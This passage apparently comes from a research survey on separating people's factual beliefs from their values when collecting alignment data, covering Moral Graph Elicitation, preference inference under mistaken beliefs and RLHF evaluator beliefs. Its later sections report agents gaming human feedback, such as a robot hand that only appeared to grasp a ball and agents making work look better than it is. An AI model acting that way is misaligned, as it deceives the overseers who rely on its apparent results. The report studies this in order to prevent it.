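Neither study had coders separate factual claims from values, so a developer should test this on its own data. Two people could independently code 200 reasons, and the developer could then compare a language model's codes with those on which the two people agree. The developer should report how many of the factual claims the model identified, because overall accuracy can mislead. If 80% of the claims are values, a model that labels every claim a value will be right 80% of the time even though it identifies no factual claims.

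The people who wrote the reasons can also check the coding. For *AI and My Values* (2026), participants chatted with a language model, which then estimated their values. In interviews, they compared charts of their values before learning which chart came from the model. A developer could similarly show annotators the coded versions of their reasons, with a deliberate mistake in some. If annotators accept the wrong versions as readily as the right ones, their approval is weak evidence that the coding is accurate.

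### Moral Graph Elicitation

An interviewer can ask about whatever a written reason leaves out. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents Moral Graph Elicitation, a method in which a chatbot based on GPT-4 conducts the interviews. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the method defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend may want a place that is intimate and open for business. Only intimacy counts as a value, because being open is just a means of getting dinner.

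Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. It had five steps:

1. Each participant picked one of three requests to ChatGPT. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old who refuses to do homework behave, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.
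2. The chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan, it asked about a choice from their own life and what they had paid attention to.
3. The chatbot left out criteria that were only means to an end and put the rest on a "values card". Participants could ask for changes, and software merged cards that seemed to express the same value.
4. GPT-4 wrote stories in which someone moves from one card's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser.
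5. If most participants who judged a pair of cards said yes, the researchers linked the two cards for that context, such as "When advising someone in distress".

The linked cards form a *moral graph*. The researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, to choose the best card for each context. If people consider card A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D also gets credit for A's win over B. The trial produced 85 cards and 100 links, and took the typical participant 15 minutes.

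At the end, participants saw their own card's position next to a card that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought that position was fair. The paper's abstract says that 89% thought the whole graph was fair, and an appendix says that 89% of those with a "less wise" card endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own. The question about position doesn't support either stronger claim. It covered only the participant's own card, and a person can accept that a vote was fair and still prefer the value that lost.

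The method could reveal agreement that isn't visible in people's verdicts. If the chatbot asked A and B about the phone ban, both might say that they look for signs that pupils feel safe, and they would get the same card. D might get that card too, despite caring much less about bullying, because a card shows what someone pays attention to but not how much weight they give it. The card also leaves out how likely each person thinks the ban is to work. The developer would learn that A and B share a concern, but could not predict from the cards who would approve of the ban.

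### Where factual beliefs enter the graph

Removing criteria that are only means to an end should remove many factual beliefs, since a means matters only to someone who believes it works. Some beliefs can still get in through the context. The request about abortion doesn't give the girl's age, how far along the pregnancy is, or whether anyone is pressuring her. Two participants with the same values may prefer different cards because one imagines a frightened 15-year-old and the other a calm student of 20. GPT-4 wrote the contexts, so if a participant judges a card for someone "in distress", the distress may be the model's assumption.

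The stories can contain factual claims too. In the one about the parent whose child won't do homework, the person moves from a card about inspiring discipline to one about igniting curiosity. They realise that both were about achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can drive these better than discipline alone. Whether curiosity works better is a factual question about children. A participant who cares just as much about achievement but thinks that discipline works better would say that the person had not become wiser. The resulting link could reflect a belief about children, even though the graph would record it as a judgment about values.

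A developer could check by also asking, "Suppose curiosity and discipline worked equally well. Did this person still become wiser?" Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a convincing story from GPT-4 might sway participants. They found that "Informed Autonomy", the most common card among participants who had considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as more people took part. They treat this as a sign that the graph brings out expertise. But people who have faced that decision may both know more facts about it and have thought harder about what matters.

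The chatbot's summary can leave out claims the participant thought important. The paper includes one full interview, with a participant who wrote that abortion is murder, that "the baby feels pain", and that it has a soul. Neither the pain nor the soul appears on the participant's card, "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. Scientists can study when a fetus becomes able to feel pain, but not whether it has a soul. The interviewer never asked whether the participant would think differently about an abortion too early for the fetus to feel pain.

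The participant then objected that the card should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would be wrong. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to the participant and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. This seems to contradict the purpose of the study, which was to combine everyone's cards into one guide for a model's behaviour. The participant finally accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians", though the card in the transcript has no such limit. So even the participant's approval may have depended on a factual belief, because it came after a misleading statement about how the researchers would use the card.

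The cards may also be too general to show which facts matter. Participants chose cards from the other two requests as wise for their own request about as often (38.3%) as they chose cards written for it (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are too broad to depend on the details of any case. In *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk about the method, Klingefjord says that the important part of a card is its list of things to pay attention to, and that its title and description matter little. One item on the "Religious Adherence" list is the consequences of not following one's beliefs. Two people could share that item and expect very different consequences, such as guilt, rejection by family, or hell.

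Keeping each interview alongside its card would preserve much of this information. *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial it ran, announced the release of data on participants' contributions. If the data include the full conversations, other researchers could code them for factual claims and count how many do not appear on any card.

### What the researchers did next

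The 2024 paper left training a model on the graph to future work. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to train an open model using the same theory of moral learning and have crowdworkers evaluate it. The grant's final report gives no results.

In a later, broader project, *Full-Stack Alignment*, the same group (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argue that companies, markets and governments, as well as AI systems, need to be aligned with people's values. They want all of them to use "thick models of value", which set rules for what counts as a value and how values relate to one another. Moral Graph Elicitation is one of their main examples. They describe the general approach as "still mostly theoretical" and ask whether the method can work with larger and more diverse populations.

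In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* (2026), Klingefjord compares values cards with Anthropic's document describing the character of its model Claude. That document breaks honesty down into seven parts, such as being truthful and not creating false impressions, much as a card lists what to pay attention to. Klingefjord praises this but objects that the document has no formal account of what makes something a value or how to revise one. Such an account would help developers separate factual beliefs from values only if it also recorded which values and links between values depend on a claim that could turn out to be false.

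## Inferring goals from choices made under mistaken beliefs

Forms, experiments and interviews all ask people for more than a verdict, so they can't show what people believed when a developer has millions of their stored choices but can't go back to them. To infer those beliefs from the choices, any learning system needs assumptions about how people choose. With suitable assumptions, a system can sometimes recover what people want even when they are wrong about the facts, but the demonstrations so far involve simulated people and robots, not moral verdicts.

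### Why choices alone are not enough

Suppose one person gives the phone ban a 0.5 chance of working and values preventing bullying at 10, while another gives it a 0.25 chance and values preventing bullying at 20. Both expect a benefit of 5 (0.5 × 10 = 0.25 × 20). If both weigh the lost freedom at 4, both score the ban at +1 and approve. Asking about bans that take away more or less freedom won't tell them apart, because both would reject a ban once the lost freedom outweighed the same benefit of 5.

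The developer might be able to tell them apart by offering each a choice between $10 if the ban works and $10 if a coin lands heads. The first person is indifferent, and the second takes the coin. The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of probability on choices like these, and proved that if a person's choices follow certain rules of consistency, they reveal a single set of probabilities and a single scale of worth. The theory assumes that an outcome has the same worth whatever else is true. But a parent who would spend the $10 on counselling if the ban failed gets more from the money in that case. This parent might take the coin despite giving the ban a 0.5 chance of working, and the developer would record too low a probability that it works.

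It isn't always clear which outcomes have a constant worth. *State-Dependent Utilities* points out that the same person can be assigned different "unique" probabilities depending on which outcomes we assume do. Suppose a euro will be worth either $1 or $2 tomorrow, and someone is indifferent between getting $10 only in the first case and getting $10 only in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to them in both cases, they think the cases are equally likely. But $10 is €10 in the first case and €5 in the second, so if a euro is instead worth the same to them in both cases, they must think the second case is twice as likely as the first.

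Moral outcomes raise the same difficulty. A day without a phone may matter more to a pupil if the threats continue, because the pupil can't call for help. Some philosophers conclude that a complete solution needs hypothetical preferences as well as actual choices, which is one more reason to ask people counterfactual questions.

### When people also reason badly

Savage's theory describes a perfectly consistent person. Real people forget things, plan badly and contradict themselves, so a learning system has to infer their errors as well as their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't reveal both. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Their first theorem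 is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. Observing the person for longer doesn't help, because the theorem assumes that the system can predict everything the person will do.

Annotator B's "no" to the phone ban, for example, has at least these explanations:

- B wants to prevent bullying and doubts that the ban would work.
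- B cares about nothing and says "no" automatically.
- B cares only about saying "no", and always does what B wants.
- B wants to say "yes", and always does the opposite of what B wants.
- B's values are the exact reverse of those in the first explanation, and so is B's reasoning.

Most people would choose the first explanation because the others are absurd. A computer needs a rule to choose, and the obvious one is Occam's razor, which means choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, the second, third and fourth explanations are among the simplest possible, because a program can build them from the behaviour itself with a few extra lines. The fifth is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. These results require a reasonable programming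 language, because someone could design a language in which the first explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is complicated, since it has to include the strength of each bias in each situation.

They conclude that a learning system needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. The system can't learn these from observation. People often agree about one another's motives and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

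The most common assumption about how people choose is that they usually pick the better option and make random errors, which are rarer when the difference between the options is large. A system that assumes this will misinterpret an error that people keep repeating. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) therefore infers people's preferences together with specific failings, such as short-sighted planning. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that people who make poor choices misunderstand how their surroundings work, and estimates the misunderstanding from their actions. Gong and Zhang (2020) took a similar approach to people who rate an agent's behaviour. Lang and colleagues (2024) studied evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did.

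### Three ways to score a clip

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed an assumption that lets a system separate goals from false beliefs in some cases. In their setting, a person sees two short clips of a robot at work, each ending before the task is finished, and picks the better one. The reward function gives each move a number, which the system must infer from the person's picks.

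The person may also care about what happens after a clip ends. The *prospects* of a position are the total reward that the person expects from there onwards. Engineers call this the position's "value", but it depends on factual beliefs as well as on what the person cares about. The three scoring rules that Marklund and Van Roy compare treat prospects differently:

partial return = sum of the rewards in the clip

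cumulative advantage = sum over moves of (reward for the move + prospects the person expects after it − prospects before it)

bootstrapped return = sum of the rewards in the clip + prospects of the position where the clip ends

Partial return is the usual assumption when developers train a system on human comparisons. It ignores anything the person expects to happen later. Cumulative advantage measures how far each move falls short of the best one available, so a clip of perfect moves scores zero. For all three rules, the system can turn scores into choices with the same formula:

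chance of picking clip 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of clip 2 − score of clip 1))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If clip 1 scores 2 points more, it is 88%.

### The treasure grid

In Marklund and Van Roy's main example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly. The grid's left edge is solid, but the person may wrongly believe that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right.

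Suppose the grid is a row of eight cells, with the robot in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 8. Each move loses 1 point and the treasure earns 10, so a cell's prospects are 10 minus the number of moves from there to the treasure. In clip A, the robot moves one cell left, to cell 1. In clip B, it moves two cells right, to cell 4. Someone who knows the edge is solid gives cell 1 prospects of 3, because the treasure is seven moves away. Someone who thinks the edge wraps round gives it 9, because one more move left should reach the treasure. Both give cell 4 prospects of 6.

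| Scoring rule | Knows the edge is solid | Thinks the edge wraps round |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | A −1, B −2 | A −1, B −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | A −2, B 0 | A 0, B −4 |
| Bootstrapped return | A +2, B +4 | A +8, B +4 |

Partial return predicts that both people prefer A, only because it is shorter. That is implausible for the person who knows the edge is solid, since A takes the robot away from the treasure. The other two rules predict that this person prefers B and the mistaken person prefers A.

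The mistaken person's picks lead to different errors depending on what the system assumes. Suppose the system correctly models the edge as solid and assumes cumulative advantage. The person thinks pushing left from cell 1 is the best move because they expect it to reach the treasure. In the system's model, the push leaves the robot where it is. A move that goes nowhere can be the best one only if it is rewarding in itself, so the system infers a large reward for pushing against the left edge. A robot that maximises this reward will stay there and keep pushing.

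A system that correctly assumes bootstrapped return attributes the person's mistake to the prospects. It can separate prospects from rewards by comparing clips that end in the same place. Suppose the robot pushes against the edge once in one clip and twice in another. Both clips end in cell 1, so the mistaken prospects of 9 cancel out. The scores are −1 + 9 = 8 and −2 + 9 = 7, and the person tends to pick the clip with one push. From this, the system learns that each push has a reward of −1. It can then discard the person's prospects and plan a route to the treasure with its own, correct map.

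This works because the clips show what happened as well as what the robot tried to do. A real person who watched the robot bump into the edge would probably also realise that the edge was solid. The model doesn't include this kind of learning, though Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding it.

### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy give two axioms as general conditions for this method to work. The first is that a reward function can express the person's preferences between complete futures, meaning that the person prefers whichever future has the higher expected total reward.

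The second is that the person has some belief about how events continue after a clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the whole future they imagine following it. The belief can be wrong, but the person must apply the same one to every clip. They must also expect the effects of a clip to fade, so that where the robot starts makes no difference to how often it visits each position in the long run.

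Marklund and Van Roy prove from these axioms that some combination of rewards and prospects explains all the person's preferences between clips. They also prove that in any such combination, the rewards alone correctly represent the person's preferences between complete futures. The system therefore doesn't need information about what the person believed.

The theorem is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because its axioms are assumptions about how people choose, which observation alone can't establish. The first axiom also plays a similar role to Savage's assumption, since it requires a move in a given position to earn the same reward whatever else is true. The requirement that effects fade looks doubtful for moral questions. For example, people judging whether a doctor should switch off a ventilator don't expect the effects to fade.

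Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but only one knew that the walls were solid. The other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so gave the other corners high prospects. Each clip showed three successive positions. The method recovered the same reward function from both people's choices, although their choices differed. When the clips in each pair ended in different cells, it needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per cell, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger prospects slowed learning, while comparing clips that ended in the same cell sped it up.

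The simulated people chose exactly as the system assumed. The next table summarises Marklund and Van Roy's findings for other cases, assuming unlimited data and a system that knows how the environment works. "Yes" means the system infers a reward function that matches the person's goals.

| How the person chooses | System assumes partial return | System assumes cumulative advantage | System assumes bootstrapped return |
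|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By cumulative advantage | Only if the person understands the surroundings | Only if the person understands the surroundings | Only if the person understands the surroundings |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest of the three assumptions, but it doesn't prevent errors if people with false beliefs choose by cumulative advantage. The two clips of a robot pushing against the edge could help show which rule people use. Among people who think the edge wraps round, those who choose by cumulative advantage score both clips at zero, because every push looks like a perfect move to them, while those who choose by bootstrapped return prefer the single push.

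### Treating a means as an end

The bottom left cell of that table is the most worrying because partial return is the usual assumption. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) examined what goes wrong there in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In their opening example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook more vegetables if Alice likes the taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if Alice dislikes vegetables and thinks they are healthy.

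They proved that if each comparison is between two single moves from the same position, a system that assumes partial return will learn the person's prospects, accurate or not, and treat them as rewards. This is a formal version of storing a belief-driven answer as a value.

The result can be very bad even if everything the person believes is true. In the paper's main example, an agent starts in a waiting state and has a small chance at each step of moving to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there it can move to a goal with a large reward before returning to the waiting state. Suppose the chance is 1% and the goal is worth 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the system wrongly gives the stepping stone a reward of 5, because people are pleased to see the agent there. Under the mistaken rewards, completing the cycle earns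 105 ÷ 102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. So the agent stays there permanently, and its true reward is −1 per step.

Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. To finish a level, the agent had to climb a ladder and get a key, but it stopped at the top of the ladder and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that learned to value the short successes could keep producing them without ever curing the patient.

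The danger is greatest when the agent can rarely reach the real goal but can return to the stepping stone as often as it likes. For example, a school assistant that had learned to value handing in phones, rather than fewer threats, could organise a collection every morning whether or not threats fell.

### What people think the AI can do

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied how people's beliefs about a robot affect their choices when they judge its moves. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a system on people's comparisons.) Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better unless the car sometimes swerves.

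The model uses cumulative advantage, but it assumes the person judges the prospects by how they expect this particular agent to behave, not how a perfect one would. Suppose a risky move leads to a point where the agent either wins 10 or loses 10, and a safe move leads to 0. If the person thinks the agent has a 0.9 chance of winning, they value the risky move at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8 and prefer it. If the true chance is 0.4, the risky move is actually worth −2, and an agent that follows the person's preference will lose more often than it wins.

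Dandekar and colleagues proved a limit on the damage under simplified conditions, in which people compare single moves without random error and the agent obeys every preference:

greatest loss in expected return = error in the person's estimate ÷ (1 − discount factor)

The discount factor is how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. If it is 0.9 and the person misjudges one move by 2 points, the loss is at most 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 points. The person's error is measured against the beliefs that would produce the best agent after training. Those aren't always beliefs in a perfect agent, because training may not be able to produce one.

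The next experiment used a simulated agent on a 7 × 7 grid, with a goal worth +200 and cliffs worth −200. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated evaluator had a belief about how often. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

| Evaluator's belief about random moves | Actual rate: 0% | Actual rate: 10% | Actual rate: 30% | Actual rate: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
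| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns, but when the actual rate was 10%, an evaluator who expected a perfect agent did better than one with the correct belief. At 30%, the correct belief beat the next best by only 0.37, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two results just overlapped.

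*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* suggests that a mistake about the agent's skill is sometimes harmless. If people choose by cumulative advantage, understand the environment, and are wrong only about how the agent will act later, a system that assumes partial or bootstrapped return still ranks courses of action correctly, given unlimited data. But the system has to infer a reward function and then use it to plan its own actions. The simulated agent instead learned its moves directly from the preferences, so it copied the evaluator's mistake.

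Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment with real people, who compared 15 pairs of clips of a self-driving car in a simulator. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and data-quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group. They used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

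People who had seen the car crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than people who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the one who saw the crash gives the more cautious answers about 31 percentage points more often than the other. The group that watched nothing didn't differ significantly from either.

Written comments suggest that the videos changed what people thought of the car's skill. The videos may also have made crashes more vivid, which could make people more cautious without changing what they expected the car to do. The experiment therefore doesn't show that beliefs about the car were the only cause.

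For alignment data, the finding matters most when annotators judge what an AI system should be allowed to do. An annotator may say that an AI agent shouldn't delete duplicate files without asking, because they expect it to delete the wrong ones. That judgment could change when a better agent comes out, even if the annotator's values stay the same. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about an agent's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour at intervals while they give feedback. A developer could also record which version of the agent annotators had in mind.

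### What people think the AI did

Evaluators can also be wrong about what has already happened. In a 2017 case, people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle, so the evaluators approved. An agent that learns from such approval can learn to appear to do the task without actually doing it.

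Lang and colleagues analysed this problem in their 2024 paper. If evaluators see only part of what happened, but the system assumes they saw everything, training can favour an agent that makes its work look better than it is, or one that wastes effort on making a good impression. In simple theoretical examples, the researchers showed that a system can learn more from the feedback if it models what the evaluators believed.

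Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, developed the idea further. Instead of assuming that people imagine every detail of what an AI system did, they describe it by a few features:

evaluator's score = sum over features of (how much of the feature the evaluator believes is present × how much the evaluator likes it)

If a system knows what an evaluator believed, it can use their scores to work out what they value. Suppose an evaluator scores code on whether it works and whether it has a security flaw. They give 5 to a working program with no flaw, and 5 to a working program with a flaw they didn't notice. If the system assumes they saw the flaw, it will infer that they don't mind flaws. If it knows they missed the flaw, it will infer only that working code is worth 5 to them, because it has no evidence yet about how they value flaws.

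The second system needs a program in which the evaluator does notice a flaw. If they give that program −3, the flaw must be worth −8, because 5 − 8 = −3. The system can then correct the score of the program with the hidden flaw from 5 to −3. The evaluator never has to find that flaw, as long as they sometimes notice flaws of the same kind. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the feedback determines the evaluator's goals if the combinations of features that the evaluator believes they have seen are varied enough to account for everything the AI might do.

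The theory assumes that the developer knows what the evaluator believed, or at least has a model flexible enough to include those beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest getting such a model from the internal workings of a language model. Developers could prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this speculative and report no experiments. A language model that can imitate an evaluator's answers also may not represent the evaluator's beliefs internally.

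### From clips to verdicts about text

A verdict on whether the school should adopt the phone ban gives a learning system much less information than a clip of a robot does. The question describes no outcome, like a clip that stops before the robot's first move. The answer therefore depends entirely on how good the person expects the results to be, which mixes their beliefs with their values. To use the bootstrapped method, a developer would have to describe how events turned out.

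Annotators could compare two stories about a school. In both, threatening messages fall from 100 a month to 30 over a year, but pupils keep their phones in only one. If the stories end in the same situation, the annotators' expectations about the future should not affect their choice, which should then show how much they value the pupils' freedom during the year. The annotators would have to accept the stated facts, and the endings would have to match in everything that affects the future, including how much pupils trust their teachers.

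The number of comparisons is another obstacle, because text can describe far more situations than a 25-cell grid can. Marklund and Van Roy explain how a neural network could estimate rewards and prospects for situations that aren't in its training data, but they didn't test one. People with different beliefs also have different prospects, so a system that pools their choices needs to model each person separately.

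Developers also don't know which scoring rule people follow when they judge text, or whether they follow one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to get people to choose in the way a system assumes, for instance by training them. But a system that assumed partial return performed poorly on choices from people trained to use partial return. The paper suggests this happened because those choices didn't contain enough information to identify the reward function.

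Lang and Forré's formula seems easier to apply to moral verdicts, because belief questions can supply the numbers that their theory takes as known. Suppose annotator A rates the phone ban at +3 on a slider and gives it a 0.7 chance of working. A also rates a ban that applies only during lessons at +2, gives it a 0.4 chance, and thinks it takes away half as much freedom. If *v* is the value A puts on preventing bullying and *f* is the badness of losing freedom under the full ban, then:

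0.7 × *v* − *f* = 3

0.4 × *v* − 0.5 × *f* = 2

The solution is *v* = 10 and *f* = 4, which are A's true values. But small errors in A's estimates can change the result a lot. If A had said 0.45 instead of 0.4 for the second ban, the solution would be *v* = 5 and *f* = 0.5, and A would seem to care half as much about bullying and hardly at all about freedom.

The two bans are too similar, since each offers A nearly the same benefit relative to the freedom it takes away. A better second item would be a ban on laptops that takes away as much freedom as the full phone ban but, in A's view, has only a 0.1 chance of preventing bullying. A would rate it at 0.1 × 10 − 4 = −3. If A overstated the chance by the same 0.05, the developer would get *v* = 10.9 and *f* = 4.6, which are close to the true values. So before collecting data, a developer can make up a few annotators with known values, add small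 errors to their probability estimates, and check whether those values can still be recovered from ratings of the planned items.
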